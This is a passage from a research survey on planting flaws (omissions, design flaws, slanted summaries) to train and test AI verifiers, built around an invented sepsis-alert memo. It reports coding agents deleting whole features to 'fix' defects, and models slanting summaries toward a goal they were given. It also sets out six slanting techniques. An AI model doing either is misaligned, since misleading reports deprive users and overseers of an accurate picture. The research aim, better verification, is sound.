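The clinical-note judges are given a source and one note, whereas the models in *AbsenceBench* were given the original document and an edited copy. Fu and colleagues removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed software changes. On a measure that penalizes both missed lines and wrongly named ones, the best model overall scored 95.4% on number sequences, 87.3% on poems and 30.9% on software changes. No model exceeded 40.0% on software changes.

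An ordinary file-comparison program would get all of these right, so the test measures whether a model notices a gap, not whether the gap matters. Two findings are still relevant to planted flaws. Models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, and a planted flaw usually removes only one fact. Marking the place of each missing line improved scores by 35.7% on average, which suggests that models have trouble attending to something that isn't there. A verifier can't have such markers in practice, because they would reveal the answer.

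Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoid asking a model for its opinion altogether. They take one fact in the source, replace it with a plausible alternative, and measure whether the unchanged summary becomes less likely:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of the summary. If the source and the summary both include the claim that nearly three quarters of primary schools did well, changing the source's figure to "two thirds" lowers ℓ, and Δ is large. If the summary leaves the figure out, Δ should be close to zero.

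They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries with four small open models. Averaging over up to three replacements for each fact gave an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825, while the best method that used only the text reached 0.640. When they used replacements from other examples, the score fell almost to chance, so the method responds to the particular fact.

It also responds to wording. After the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source reversed the result. An automatic audit also found construction defects in 12 of the 80 test pairs, although the results hardly changed without those pairs. In several examples, the "omission" is a vaguer phrase, such as "a large share" for "nearly three quarters", which is milder than deleting a fact.

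The method may also misjudge the sepsis memo. If the records said that the alert caught 36 of 40 cases at Hospital B instead of 20, the true total would be 336, not the memo's 320. A model that did the sum would assign the memo a lower probability, and the method would then count the memo as covering Hospital B's results, when it only includes them in a total.

| Set-up | What the verifier receives | What it still has to work out |
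|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | The original and the edited text | Which lines are missing |
| Fox and colleagues, open question | The source and one text | Which facts matter, and whether any is missing |
| Fox and colleagues, listed facts | One text and a list of facts from the source | Whether the text states each fact |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues | The source, one text and a single chosen fact | Whether the text depends on that fact |

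Only the open question resembles ordinary reviewing, where the reviewer is given neither the original nor the list. The pipeline works around the missing list by writing its own, and *COVERAGE-TRACE* could in principle test each entry. Karkehabadi and colleagues do not include choosing the facts in their method.

### Missing code, steps and edge cases

Omissions are easier to detect in code than in prose, because tests can show that something is missing. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a language model alternately break and repair real software projects. In one method of breaking them, the model removes whole files or large blocks of code, then adjusts the rest so the program still runs. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage, so the result resembles a real bug that escaped testing.

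Before using a bug, the researchers run the original tests to confirm that enough of them now fail. They also restore each changed file by itself. If this doesn't make at least one failing test pass, that file had nothing to do with the bug and they reject the whole item. The reward discourages bugs that are too easy or impossible to repair. If a share s of the repair attempts succeeds, the model that made the bug receives a reward of 1 − 1.8s, or −0.8 if all or none succeed. In practice, this reward made little difference compared with simply rewarding valid bugs.

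The kind of bug mattered more. Without detailed guidance, the model tended to change a single line, such as a 0 to a 1, and training on those bugs helped least. Removing code worked better, probably because the repairing model had to understand what the missing part did. A mixture of removing code and undoing past changes worked best. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that removal teaches a narrow kind of repair, since the model mostly rebuilds code from scratch, and that real projects are rarely missing code in this way.

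This task is also easier than finding an omission, because the repairing model receives the deleted tests as a description of what the program should do, so it knows roughly what is missing. To train a verifier, one could give it the program and its documentation without those tests, and keep them as part of the answer key.

An unhandled edge case is a smaller omission, in which the code works on ordinary inputs but fails on an unusual one. *SWE-smith* (2025) includes a prompt for planting bugs that suggests, among other things, ignoring boundary cases such as an empty array. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) similarly asks for failures on empty inputs and boundary values that leave the rest of the system working. The *SWE-smith* prompt requires the bug to break an existing test, which makes the damage easy to confirm but limits the bugs to cases somebody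 has already thought of. The edge cases that cause trouble in practice often have no test, so a perturber should also write a new input that exposes the failure.

If a model writes those new tests, they may reject correct programs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on answer keys and test suites, model-written suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, often because they required behavior that wasn't in the specification. Discarding any suite that rejected a program known to be correct solved most of this, but it also removed the majority of the suites. Tests for a planted edge case can be filtered the same way, by discarding any that reject the clean twin.

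Deliberate bugs may be too simple. *BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs that an agent planted on request with bugs that it introduced by accident while adding a new feature, and the accidental ones were harder for all three models to fix. A similar approach might work for prose, where one could ask a model to cut a memo to half its length and then check which of the listed facts are missing.

Agents also produce omissions when they are supposed to be removing flaws. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), coding agents had to fix the problems in a proposed software change, and they often deleted the whole feature containing the defect. Claude Fable did this in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. When the workflow reported removed features back to the agent, the numbers fell to 0, 2 and 7. The workflow's check compares what existed before with what exists afterwards. Like a check against a list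 of facts, it can miss changes it doesn't cover, as it did when one agent emptied a file instead of deleting it.

The same procedure works for plans, even though they have no tests to run. Suppose the sepsis memo includes a plan for Hospital A: run the alert alongside the nurses for three months, compare the results, name a doctor to answer the alert at night, and then end nurse screening. If a perturber deletes the three-month overlap but leaves in the instruction to compare results, the verifier may notice that the instruction no longer makes sense. Deleting the step that names a night doctor leaves the rest of the plan coherent. To omit an edge case, the perturber could remove a line on what staff should do when the hospital's computers are down. A reviewer can confirm that either deletion matters by following one patient through the plan, such as someone who deteriorates at three in the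 morning, and checking whether the plan still ensures that someone responds.

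## Planting inferior design and research choices

A plan can include every step and still be badly designed. Suppose the two hospitals run a pilot before they choose between the alert and the nurses, and 100 of the patients have sepsis. Within six hours of admission, the alert flags 60 of them and the nurses flag 70. Over the whole stay, the alert flags 80. Early treatment matters in sepsis, so the sound plan compares the two methods at six hours, when the nurses have flagged more cases, 70 to 60. The tampered plan counts the nurses' flags at six hours but the alert's flags at any point in the stay, so the alert appears to catch more cases, 80 to 70.

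Each half of the tampered plan is defensible on its own. Nurses screen patients on admission, so six hours is a natural limit for them, and the alert runs day and night, so it seems natural to count everything it catches. The fault is using the two counts together to support the claim that the alert finds sepsis early enough to replace the nurses. If the hospitals only wanted to know how many patients the alert would ever flag, 80 would be the right figure.

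Inferior designs are hard to plant because whether a design is inferior depends on the claim it is meant to support, whereas a wrong total is wrong whatever the memo is for. The perturber has to find a choice that competent researchers sometimes make and put it where it defeats the purpose of the study. Any verifier will notice a choice that is too crude, but if the choice is too mild, reviewers will call it a reasonable tradeoff, as they often did with the *Tampered ML* pairs they rejected.

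*Not Search, But Scan* (2026), a benchmark built on academic papers, includes instructions for planting errors. They define a design flaw strictly, as one that leaves the effect impossible to identify "even with infinite data and perfect measurement". The tampered pilot has such a flaw. With 10,000 cases the hospitals would know both counts more precisely, but they would still be comparing six hours with a whole stay.

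The perturber replaces "within six hours" with "at any point in the stay" in one clause, and this reverses the result. The recommendation, the estimate of how many cases the hospitals will miss, and any savings on nursing staff all change with it. A verifier that checks the finished memo sentence by sentence will find that each of these conclusions follows from the one before.

### How Tampered ML plants a worse design

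Ebadian and colleagues built *Tampered ML* from papers that three leading machine learning conferences selected for talks or spotlights between 2024 and 2026. A model scores each paper on six criteria, such as whether it has a testable hypothesis and at least two well-described experiments. A paper needs 8 of 12 points. A model then picks an experiment that the paper's argument depends on and extracts a list of facts about it. Papers often report many variants of one experiment, which a model can easily mix up, so several independent checkers compare the list with the paper, and a majority must find it faithful.

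Next, a model turns the list into a written proposal. Checkers compare the proposal with the list, and another check tests whether a reader could follow it without the paper. If the list or the proposal fails, the model gets one chance to repair it using the checkers' comments. The team discards it if it fails again.

A model plans a flaw only after this step, then edits the proposal to match. For the pilot, the list of facts might include the claim about early detection, the 100 cases, and a six-hour limit for both methods. The planned flaw would be to keep the limit for the nurses but drop it for the alert, so that a late flag counts as an early one.

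The edited proposal then has to pass four more gates:

1. The altered detail must really differ from the paper, because an apparent flaw may match another variant that the original researchers also ran.
2. The edit must change the experiment that somebody would carry out. A team that followed the sound plan for the pilot would report 60 against 70, and a team that followed the tampered one would report 80 against 70.
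3. The verifier must be able to find the flaw without the paper. The tampered pilot passes because it gives both time limits.
4. No stray comment or unnatural wording may give the tampered version away.

After removing pairs that some models found easy, the team had 1,858 pairs from 981 papers. The median edit changes 2.0% of the text, and every edit changes less than 10%. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the extraction, planted the flaws and ran most of the gates. Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge that models may misjudge how severe a methodological flaw is, and that such errors could affect the benchmark.

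### Eight kinds of design flaw

The team sorted the flaws into eight categories. The examples below are invented and all concern a trial of the sepsis alert. The examples for "degenerate comparison" and "circular evaluation" are based on the ordinary meaning of those names.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | The hospital adds a second night doctor in the week that it switches on the alert. |
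| Blocked mechanism | The alert should help most where nurses rarely see patients, but the trial takes place in intensive care, where staff watch them constantly. |
| Measurement mismatch | The claim is that the alert speeds up treatment, but the trial counts how many alerts staff open. |
| Unfair comparison | The alert has access to blood results, and the nurses do not. |
| Degenerate comparison | The trial includes only patients whom both the alert and the nurses flagged, so neither can do better than the other. |
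| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The statistical test assumes independent cases, but some patients appear several times. |
| Circular evaluation | A patient counts as a true case of sepsis only if the alert flagged them. |
| Data leakage | The company sets the alert's threshold on the same patients it later uses to test the alert. |

The pilot's mismatched time limits would count as an unfair comparison, because the alert gets a more favorable scoring rule. Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the pairs, unmet prerequisites 7.8% and data leakage only 2.8%. Leakage is one of the best-known mistakes in machine learning, so the difficulty filter may have removed many examples of it.

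All eight could produce a proposal in which every sentence describes something a researcher might sensibly do. Even the leaked threshold would be acceptable if the company only wanted to set up the alert for those patients and made no claim about others.

### How often models choose the sound design

Ebadian and colleagues give each model the research question and both designs and ask it to choose the sounder one. They ask twice, swapping the order of the designs, and report two figures. *Per-order accuracy* scores each answer separately, so guessing gives 50%. *Both-orders accuracy* counts a pair only if both answers are right, so guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. A model that always picked whichever design came first would get 50% per-order accuracy and 0% both-orders accuracy.

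Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, scored 79.6% on the 1,714 pairs it judged, but counting its refusals as errors lowers this to 73.5%. A perfect score isn't realistic, since human reviewers' verdicts suggest that about one pair in seven has no clear flaw.

Opus 4.6 had a per-order accuracy of about 66% and a both-orders accuracy of 43%. A pair it judged correctly in only one order counts as half right in the first measure and wrong in the second, so the order of presentation changed its answer on about 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of the pairs.

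Models that got only one order right usually did so when the sound design came first. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, the reasoning behind its correct answer explained the planted flaw properly 92.0% of the time, so these answers don't seem to come just from a preference for the first option. The model could usually see the flaw, but still chose the flawed design when it read that one first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model judges the sound one.

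Reviewers rarely have two versions to compare, so the team also had models score each proposal alone from 0 to 100. They averaged each proposal's scores over three attempts and calculated paired discrimination, for which chance is again 50%. Opus 5 did best, at 68.8%. This should be compared with per-order accuracy (86% to 88% for the two strongest models on the full set) rather than the 77.9% figure, which has a different chance level. Every model did worse when scoring proposals alone, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

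Even 68.8% probably overstates the model's ability, because judges do better at telling paired texts apart than at judging single texts. Comparing and scoring also seem to measure partly different things, since the correlation between the pairs a model solved by comparing and those it solved by scoring was only 0.17 to 0.26. A verifier that has learned to compare paired proposals may therefore be much less useful on single ones, which is a reason to include single proposals in its training.

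More reasoning helped every model, with diminishing returns, but did not make up for using a weaker model. Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings.

### Why models preferred the flawed version

When Ebadian and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong choices, they found that models often noticed the relevant problem but gave it too little weight. Some treated detail as a sign of rigor. One model saw that the captions in the tampered design leaked information the system under test should not have had. It still preferred that design because the text disclosed the leak, while the other design left the procedure unspecified. Another model favored a tampered design for following common practice in its field and marked the sound design down as less standard.

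Models also repeated the tampered text's justification as if it were evidence. For example, the tampered pilot might include the sentence "the alert operates continuously, so we count flags from the full stay". The alert does operate continuously, but that doesn't justify the comparison, and a verifier that repeats the sentence has not checked whether the nurses got the same amount of time.

Some models contradicted themselves when the order of the two designs was swapped. One objected that leaving certain failures out of a win rate "raises a red flag", but in the other order it praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under study. Other models misapplied sound principles, or criticized both designs without identifying the decisive problem. A few claimed to remember the published paper but described it incorrectly. Building the pairs from work that no model has seen in training,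 rather than from well-known papers, would avoid this last error.

A perturber can exploit these habits by giving the worse choice a plausible reason and precise details. But the sound versions need reasons and details of the same quality, or the verifier will learn to distrust any design that comes with an explanation.

#### Telling the model that a flaw exists

The team then tested hints on 896 pairs on which at least one of three strong models had failed. Both models tested, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better when told that one design contained a planted flaw and asked which one. Naming the category of flaw produced the largest further gain. Reviewing each design separately and sorting the criticisms by severity also helped, and did not require revealing that anyone had tampered with the text.

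This fits the idea that models can often recognize a flaw when they search for one. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study with a similar result: GPT-4 struggled to identify errors in 13 papers when asked for a general review and did better when asked specifically for errors. But some of the improvement on the 896 pairs may be regression to the mean, because the team chose them for failures under the original prompt.

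The hints also carry no risk of false alarms in this setting, because one of the two designs always has a flaw. In ordinary reviewing, where many proposals are sound, the same instruction could make a verifier invent objections. Naming a category seems safer as a routine check. A verifier could go through all eight categories for every proposal, as long as "no flaw of this kind" is an acceptable answer and its training includes sound proposals for which that answer is right.

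### Planting faults in whole papers

A verifier that reads a complete paper has to find the flaw as well as judge it. The perturber also has more places to break the link between evidence and claim. For example, it can leave the design unchanged and alter the paper's conclusions.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, mostly take that approach. They treat a paper as a hierarchy in which a method produces results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support findings. A model extracts this structure from a paper and breaks one of the links. It might change a finding that a system "outperforms text-only baselines and prior speech LLM methods" into a claim that it outperforms all existing models, which the experiments never tested. It might also add an unsupported improvement to a conclusion, or weaken a result and leave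 the conclusion unchanged. The model then edits the relevant passages to match the change.

They made 391 flawed versions of 133 papers, along with 540 sham edits that changed the spelling, layout or grammar but not the substance. Several AI review systems then assessed the originals and the edited copies. A good reviewer should write more about soundness, make fewer positive remarks and give a lower score when the logic is faulty. For every system, the flaws had no significantly greater effect on these measures than the sham edits.

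To check that the measures could detect a difference, Dycke and Gurevych simulated a reviewer that noticed every flaw. They paraphrased the review of the original paper, added a comment on the flaw and lowered the score. The effect was 1.702 times the spread that harmless edits produced, against 0.126 for the best real system. This shows that the measures work, but the simulated reviewer had an easier task because it reworded an existing review, while the real systems wrote a new one each time. Their reviews varied so much that those of an original and its harmlessly edited copy had only 27% to 57% of their points in common. This variation could have hidden a small but real response to the flaws. The systems also used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, so the result may not hold for current ones.

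Without the sham edits, any difference between two reviews could be mistaken for a response to the flaw. A test of this kind should compare each flawed paper with several harmlessly edited copies, as Dycke and Gurevych recommend.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, removed or obscured essential technical details in 508 accepted papers and had GPT-4o review them. The overall rating fell by only 0.07 on a ten-point scale. The presentation score fell significantly but the soundness score did not, so the model apparently mistook missing technical details for poor writing.

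Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as a senior reviewer that sees the other reviews and the authors' reply. It rated the damaged papers up to 0.48 points higher than the originals. But planting typos and disorganized text raised the ratings by almost as much, up to 0.47 points, so the missing methods probably explain little of the increase.

#### Asking for the error directly

*FLAWS* asks models to find a paper's most serious errors rather than write a general review. A model lists the paper's main claims, then plants a conceptual error that undermines one of them, editing several passages if necessary to keep the text coherent. The error may also affect text that was not edited. For example, a new description of an algorithm's goal can make an existing statement about its running time false. Xi and colleagues therefore have a model list every affected passage. A verifier can return up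 to ten excerpts and succeeds if any of them matches a listed passage.

Grading by this rule takes little effort, and the results agreed closely with human judgments of whether a model had located the error. The rule works less well for non-local flaws because it ignores the explanation. A verifier that quoted the pilot's time limits and objected that six hours was too short would pass, even though its explanation was wrong. A grader could keep the list of affected passages and also require the verifier to give the reason in the answer key.

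The resulting benchmark has 713 flawed papers, each with one planted error. They come from a pool of 623 originals, so some originals appear twice with different errors. GPT 5, the best of five models, located the error in 39.1% of the flawed papers when all ten of its excerpts counted, but in 9.0% when only the first did. The cases are deliberately hard, because Xi and colleagues had the models that planted the errors try to find them and discarded any that the models found. Only about 5% of the errors that GPT 5 proposed survived all the filters.

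The filtering changed the mix of errors as well as their difficulty. Implementation errors, which include mismatches between theory and experiments, fell from 24% of GPT 5's valid errors to 6% of those in the final benchmark. Most of them were removed when GPT 5 itself judged which errors would be easy to spot. Anyone training a verifier on design flaws should recount each category after filtering.

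Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, reports higher detection rates with newer models. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 types that covered statistics, causal inference and whether a measure captures what it should. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. For example, no system noticed that one paper lacked a statement that all measures and exclusions had been reported.

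The scores are hard to compare with those in *FLAWS* because Litvak did not limit the number of comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 across the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments that did not match a planted error were correct. Litvak also used a model to match comments to errors and checked only some of the planted errors himself.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures false alarms on clean papers, but only tests for "objective, localisable defects" such as wrong numbers and unsupported citations. Design flaws would need a similar test. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to distinguishing local from non-local flaws, because it includes both errors visible within one section and errors that require reasoning across sections. However, an error that spans two sections may just be a number that differs between them, and a design flaw may fit in one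 sentence, as it does in the pilot.

### Human reviewers

People miss planted errors too. Journal reviewers missed them in the trials described earlier, and Xi and colleagues cite a survey of controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and still recommended accepting the papers.

It is less clear how people compare with models on design flaws. In *Tampered ML*, graduate-level validators preferred the sound design in 59% of 210 pairs before they learned which was which. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of human performance, because the sample favored hard pairs and validators could answer "unclear". Dycke and Gurevych argue for dividing the work between people and models. They suggest that models are good at recalling background knowledge, such as the correct form of a standard formula, and that people should judge whether the results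 support the conclusions. Opus 5's results suggest that this division may already be out of date for short proposals, although a person would still have to check the model's judgments of single designs.

### Inferior software architecture

These benchmarks all use research papers or proposals, but the same procedure should work for software architecture, the high-level choices about how the parts of a program fit together. Whether an architectural choice is sound depends on the requirements. Suppose the sepsis alert has to flag patients within six hours of admission. In the sound architecture, it reads blood results from the hospital's live system. The perturber changes one phrase in the design document so that the alert reads a copy that the hospital updates at midnight, "to reduce load on the live system".

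Copying data overnight is common, and the stated reason is true. The data copying and the patient risk calculation both work, so each can pass its own tests. But if a patient arrives at 8 a.m. and the blood result comes back at 9, the alert cannot use the result until midnight, 16 hours after admission. The same architecture would work well for a monthly report on sepsis.

The answer key therefore has to include the six-hour requirement, and the verifier needs to see it in the project's documents. Without it, the overnight copy is a defensible tradeoff between speed and load. The key should also describe the repair as a result (the alert must receive new blood results in time to act on them) rather than a specific code change, since several architectures would achieve this.

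The best place to plant such a flaw is probably the design document, before anyone writes the program. The perturber can change a phrase there and leave everything else alone. In a finished program, the same decision may affect dozens of files, and a perturber that rewrites them all is likely to introduce other bugs. The verifier might then catch one of those bugs and earn a reward without noticing the inferior architecture.

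## Slanting a summary while keeping it true

A text can also mislead when the work behind it is sound and every statement in it is true. In a *slanted summary*, the source supports every sentence but not the conclusion a reader draws from them. Unlike removing a fact completely, slanting can leave all the evidence in the document.

A perturber can slant the sepsis memo with four sentences. Suppose an appendix gives each hospital's screening results, with Hospital B's 40 cases broken down by month, and the perturber replaces the body of the memo with the sentences in the first column.

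| Sentence in the slanted memo | Support in the records | What a manager may infer |
|---|---|---|
| "The alert led to 40 more cases caught." | 320 cases against 280 | The alert did better at each hospital. |
| "It missed a third fewer cases than the nurses." | 80 missed against 120 | The alert is safer everywhere. |
| "Hospital B is a small site with variable results." | 40 of the 400 cases; by month, the alert caught 7 of 13, 3 of 12 and 10 of 15 | Hospital B's figures are too erratic to matter. |
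| "The appendix gives the figures for each hospital." | It does. | Nothing in the appendix changes the picture. |

The 40 extra cases are the 48 that the alert gained at Hospital A minus the 8 it lost at Hospital B. The alert's results at Hospital B did vary, but the nurses caught 9, 8 and 11 cases in the same three months, more than the alert each time. A manager who trusts the memo will probably switch to the alert at both hospitals.

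The slanted memo makes no recommendation. If it said "Use the alert at both hospitals," a verifier could quote that sentence as a claim the records don't support, so the perturber has to let the reader draw that conclusion.

### Six ways to slant

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define *paltering* as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. They distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, in which someone passively leaves out relevant information. (Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a page on where the data in that paper came from, on which the authors can also explain a decision to retract it or not. The paper is therefore a safer source for a definition than for experimental results.)

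Paltering requires intent. In Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers describes a communicator who "knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion". A perturber fits this description because someone has instructed it to mislead. But a verifier shouldn't have to prove intent, because a hurried analyst who likes the alert could write the same four sentences in good faith and mislead the manager just as much.

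*Framing* is a broader term than slanting. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) draws on the communication scholar Robert Entman and describes framing as shaping how people interpret events by selecting, emphasizing, omitting and organizing information. A framed account may be fair, so the research on framing is most useful here as a guide to the ways a summary can be slanted.

The slanted memo uses several of them. Its body includes only the combined results (*selection*). It opens with the alert's success (*order*) and gives two sentences to that success and one to Hospital B (*emphasis*). It uses an exact figure for the good news, "40 more cases", but an adjective for the bad, "variable" (*precision*). The phrase "small site" encourages the manager to discount whatever follows (*wording*).

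The sixth is the choice of *baseline* or denominator. The difference between 320 and 280 cases can be stated as ten percentage points, 14% more cases caught, or a third fewer missed, and a writer can pick whichever sounds best. Pooling the hospitals is also a choice of denominator. If the manager asked about Hospital B, the perturber could reply that the alert caught half the cases there, which sounds respectable if the manager doesn't know that the nurses caught 70%.

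### Why checks of factual support pass these texts

A common way to check a text is to split it into separate claims and count how many the source supports. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gives FActScore as an example. The slanted memo would get a perfect score. A check for missing facts doesn't help much either, because Hospital B's figures are in the appendix, like the restated facts that Fox and colleagues' pipeline skipped.

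Both checks compare what is written with the source, but the false claim in a slanted memo is only implied. A verifier can get around this by writing down what the manager would conclude ("the alert catches more cases than the nurses at both hospitals") and checking that sentence against the records, where Hospital B's figures contradict it. Predicting the conclusion is the difficult part, since it depends on who is reading and why.

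### Planting a slant step by step

*JANUS* starts with a closed list of facts for each decision. A language model proposed three in favor and three against. The researchers kept a fact only if it could affect the decision, was realistic, clearly counted for or against the choice for the person concerned, and didn't repeat another fact. They changed 6.7% of the unfavorable facts but only 1.7% of the favorable ones, so a model's list of drawbacks probably needs closer checking than its list of benefits.

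Next, someone writes down the wrong impression in one sentence, along with the reader and the question the reader has to answer. For the memo, the sentence might be "A manager deciding where to use the alert will believe that it beats the nurses at both hospitals."

The perturber then writes the slanted version and a clean version from the same facts. A slant may affect nearly every sentence, so the two bodies can't differ by only one edit, as they can when the flaw is a changed figure. The two versions should at least have the same length, tone and appendix. The clean memo could open with "The alert caught 48 more cases than the nurses at Hospital A and eight fewer at Hospital B."

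The next step is to check each sentence against the source. One summary in *JANUS* shows why. The model was writing for an insurance program that wanted more families to enroll, and it described an annual maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". This is slanting, because the figure is still right. But the model also claimed that the plan's limits on out-of-network care kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supports. If a perturber left that claim in, the verifier could catch it and miss the slant. The word "variable" in the sepsis memo passes this check only because the monthly figures do vary.

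The last step is to check that the slant changes the reader's impression. One reader gets the slanted memo, another gets the clean twin, and a third works through the records. All three then say which hospitals should use the alert. The slant has worked if the first reader says "both" and the other two say "only Hospital A". Trials of how spin changes people's judgments make a similar comparison. If the readers are models, one given the whole file may read the appendix as carefully as the opening line, which a busy manager will not do. It is probably better to show the simulated manager only the first page and give the verifier everything.

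### Misleading summaries written by people

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) commissioned misleading summaries to test critics. Contractors wrote questions about a passage and answered them, mostly with short summaries of one aspect of the text. For some questions, they also wrote a misleading answer, which had to be clearly wrong but take readers a long time to recognize as wrong. The researchers asked for severe flaws of different kinds, such as contradicting something hard to find in the passage or omitting an important detail that readers could easily overlook. The writer of each misleading answer also wrote the critiques that a good reviewer should make, usually just one, which served as an early form of answer key.

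Other contractors then listed every flaw they could find in the answers. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques written by a model. The writers of the misleading answers judged whether these reviewers had found the intended flaw. Reviewers with help found it 45% of the time (±5 points), compared with 27% (±5 points) for those without. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a 50% increase, but going from 27% to 45% is an increase of about two thirds. The help did not seem to make reviewers accept bad critiques, since the writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers.

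But few of these answers seem to have been slanted in the sense used here. Saunders and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen examples. Five contain a false statement, such as the claim that soldiers took a girl's mother when they had taken her father. Two are blank, and one is the overstatement "Earthquakes can't be predicted." Only the other two mislead by leaving out a key point.

One of those two concerns the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury. The honest answer lists several and ends by saying there are almost 50 in all. The misleading answer drops that last sentence, so the list looks complete. Neither reviewer noticed the omission. Both complained instead about the details on the customs division, and they gave the misleading answer 6 and 5 out of 7, the same scores two other reviewers gave the honest one. This is a single example, but the improvement from 27% to 45% may come more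 from finding false statements than from finding slants.

### What models do when they have something to promote

*JANUS* tests slanting more directly. It has 160 invented scenarios in eight fields, including finance, health care and law, in which someone has to make a decision. A model writes two summaries for that person from the same six facts, given in the same shuffled order. It writes one under a neutral instruction and the other under an instruction that gives it a role and a goal but doesn't ask it to deceive anyone. For example, the role might be an enrollment specialist whose program wants more families to join.

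Giannouris and colleagues tested 12 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The goal hardly affected which facts the summaries contained. Coverage fell from 99.3% to 98.9% for favorable facts and from 99.6% to 98.5% for adverse facts. A verifier that only checked whether the facts were present would have found very little wrong.

The order of the facts changed more. The researchers gave each pairing of a favorable and an adverse fact 1 point if the favorable fact came first, 0 if it came second, and half a point if both first appeared in the same sentence. The goal raised the average score by 0.106, a net shift of about one pairing in ten, and the increase was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 configurations.

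The wording changed in all 12. Here, a judge model scored how each sentence presented a fact, with 1 for wording that favored the goal, −1 for wording that worked against it and 0 for neutral wording, and the average rose by 0.202. The results for emphasis were more mixed. This measure compares the amount of text on each side:

emphasis = (text on favorable facts − text on adverse facts) / (text on both)

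A summary with 30 words on the benefits and 10 on the drawbacks would score 0.5. The goal raised emphasis significantly in seven configurations. Models also dropped slightly more of the numbers on average.

The exact figures warrant caution, partly because the judge was a small model that agreed with the researchers' own scores on 79 of 100 sentences. The neutral instruction also told models to use only the facts provided, while the other instruction did not. When the researchers deleted that line and retested two models, the shift in wording barely changed, but the shift in order shrank by about a quarter in one model and a third in the other.

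It is also unclear how many of these summaries would mislead someone. Two annotators compared the neutral and goal-driven summaries for the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which summary was which. They judged that the goal-driven summary gave a better impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of their verdicts on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring ones. The scores therefore track misleading slant to some extent, but in nearly half of the verdicts on the high-scoring pairs, the annotators did not pick the goal-driven summary as misleading. The test with readers is still necessary, because a summary can be reordered and reworded without misleading anyone.

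These results suggest that a model told only to promote something will mostly move the good news forward and soften the bad. That would give the verifier little practice at catching misleading denominators, which *JANUS* does not measure. The perturber's instructions should therefore specify which slanting techniques to use. An instruction to keep the practical weight of every fact reduced the shift in wording by nearly two thirds in both models tested, so it may also help in writing clean twins.

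### Comparing two readers' impressions

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, base their method on the comparison between readers. They study news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before deciding whether to open an article. In one example, the headline says Turkish soldiers are standing guard in a square in Istanbul. A model given only the preview inferred that the soldiers were keeping order, but the article is about a failed military coup.

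The researchers had one model describe what a reader would understand from the preview and then from the full article. The model labeled the preview misleading if the article overturned the preview's basic picture of the event, such as who was responsible or how serious it was, and sound if the article only added detail. A second model from another company repeated the process, and the researchers kept only the previews on which the two models agreed, which was more than 84% of them. This produced 6,000 previews, half of them misleading. Human annotators agreed with about 94% of the labels in the test set, but the agreement filter had already removed many borderline cases.

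The researchers then gave other models both the preview and the article and asked whether the preview was misleading.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Sound previews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 42% | 5% |
| The same size, reasoning version | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 76% | 4% |
| The same size, reasoning version | 76% | 19% |
| 8 billion, trained on labels only | 75% | 7% |
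| 8 billion, trained on labels and explanations | 88% | 16% |

The smaller reasoning model caught many more misleading previews than its plain counterpart but also flagged nearly a third of the sound ones. The larger reasoning model showed no such gain and raised more false alarms. Training with explanations, which also gave the model the two readers' impressions to compare, produced the highest detection rate. Li, Wu and colleagues credit this to the model learning to reason from the difference between the impressions. Some of the gain may come from a greater tendency to flag previews, because overall accuracy was only two points higher than with training on labels alone (86% compared with 84%).

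Models rewrote misleading headlines far more successfully when they had an explanation. They succeeded 17% of the time when they knew only that the headline was misleading. Some previews had no small repair. GPT-5 was allowed to add at most three words to a headline. It fixed 78% of the misleading previews in the test set when it could change the style and 54% when it had to preserve it. Sometimes the picture caused the wrong impression, and no headline could correct it. The answer key for a slanted text may therefore have to accept a restructured passage as the smallest repair.

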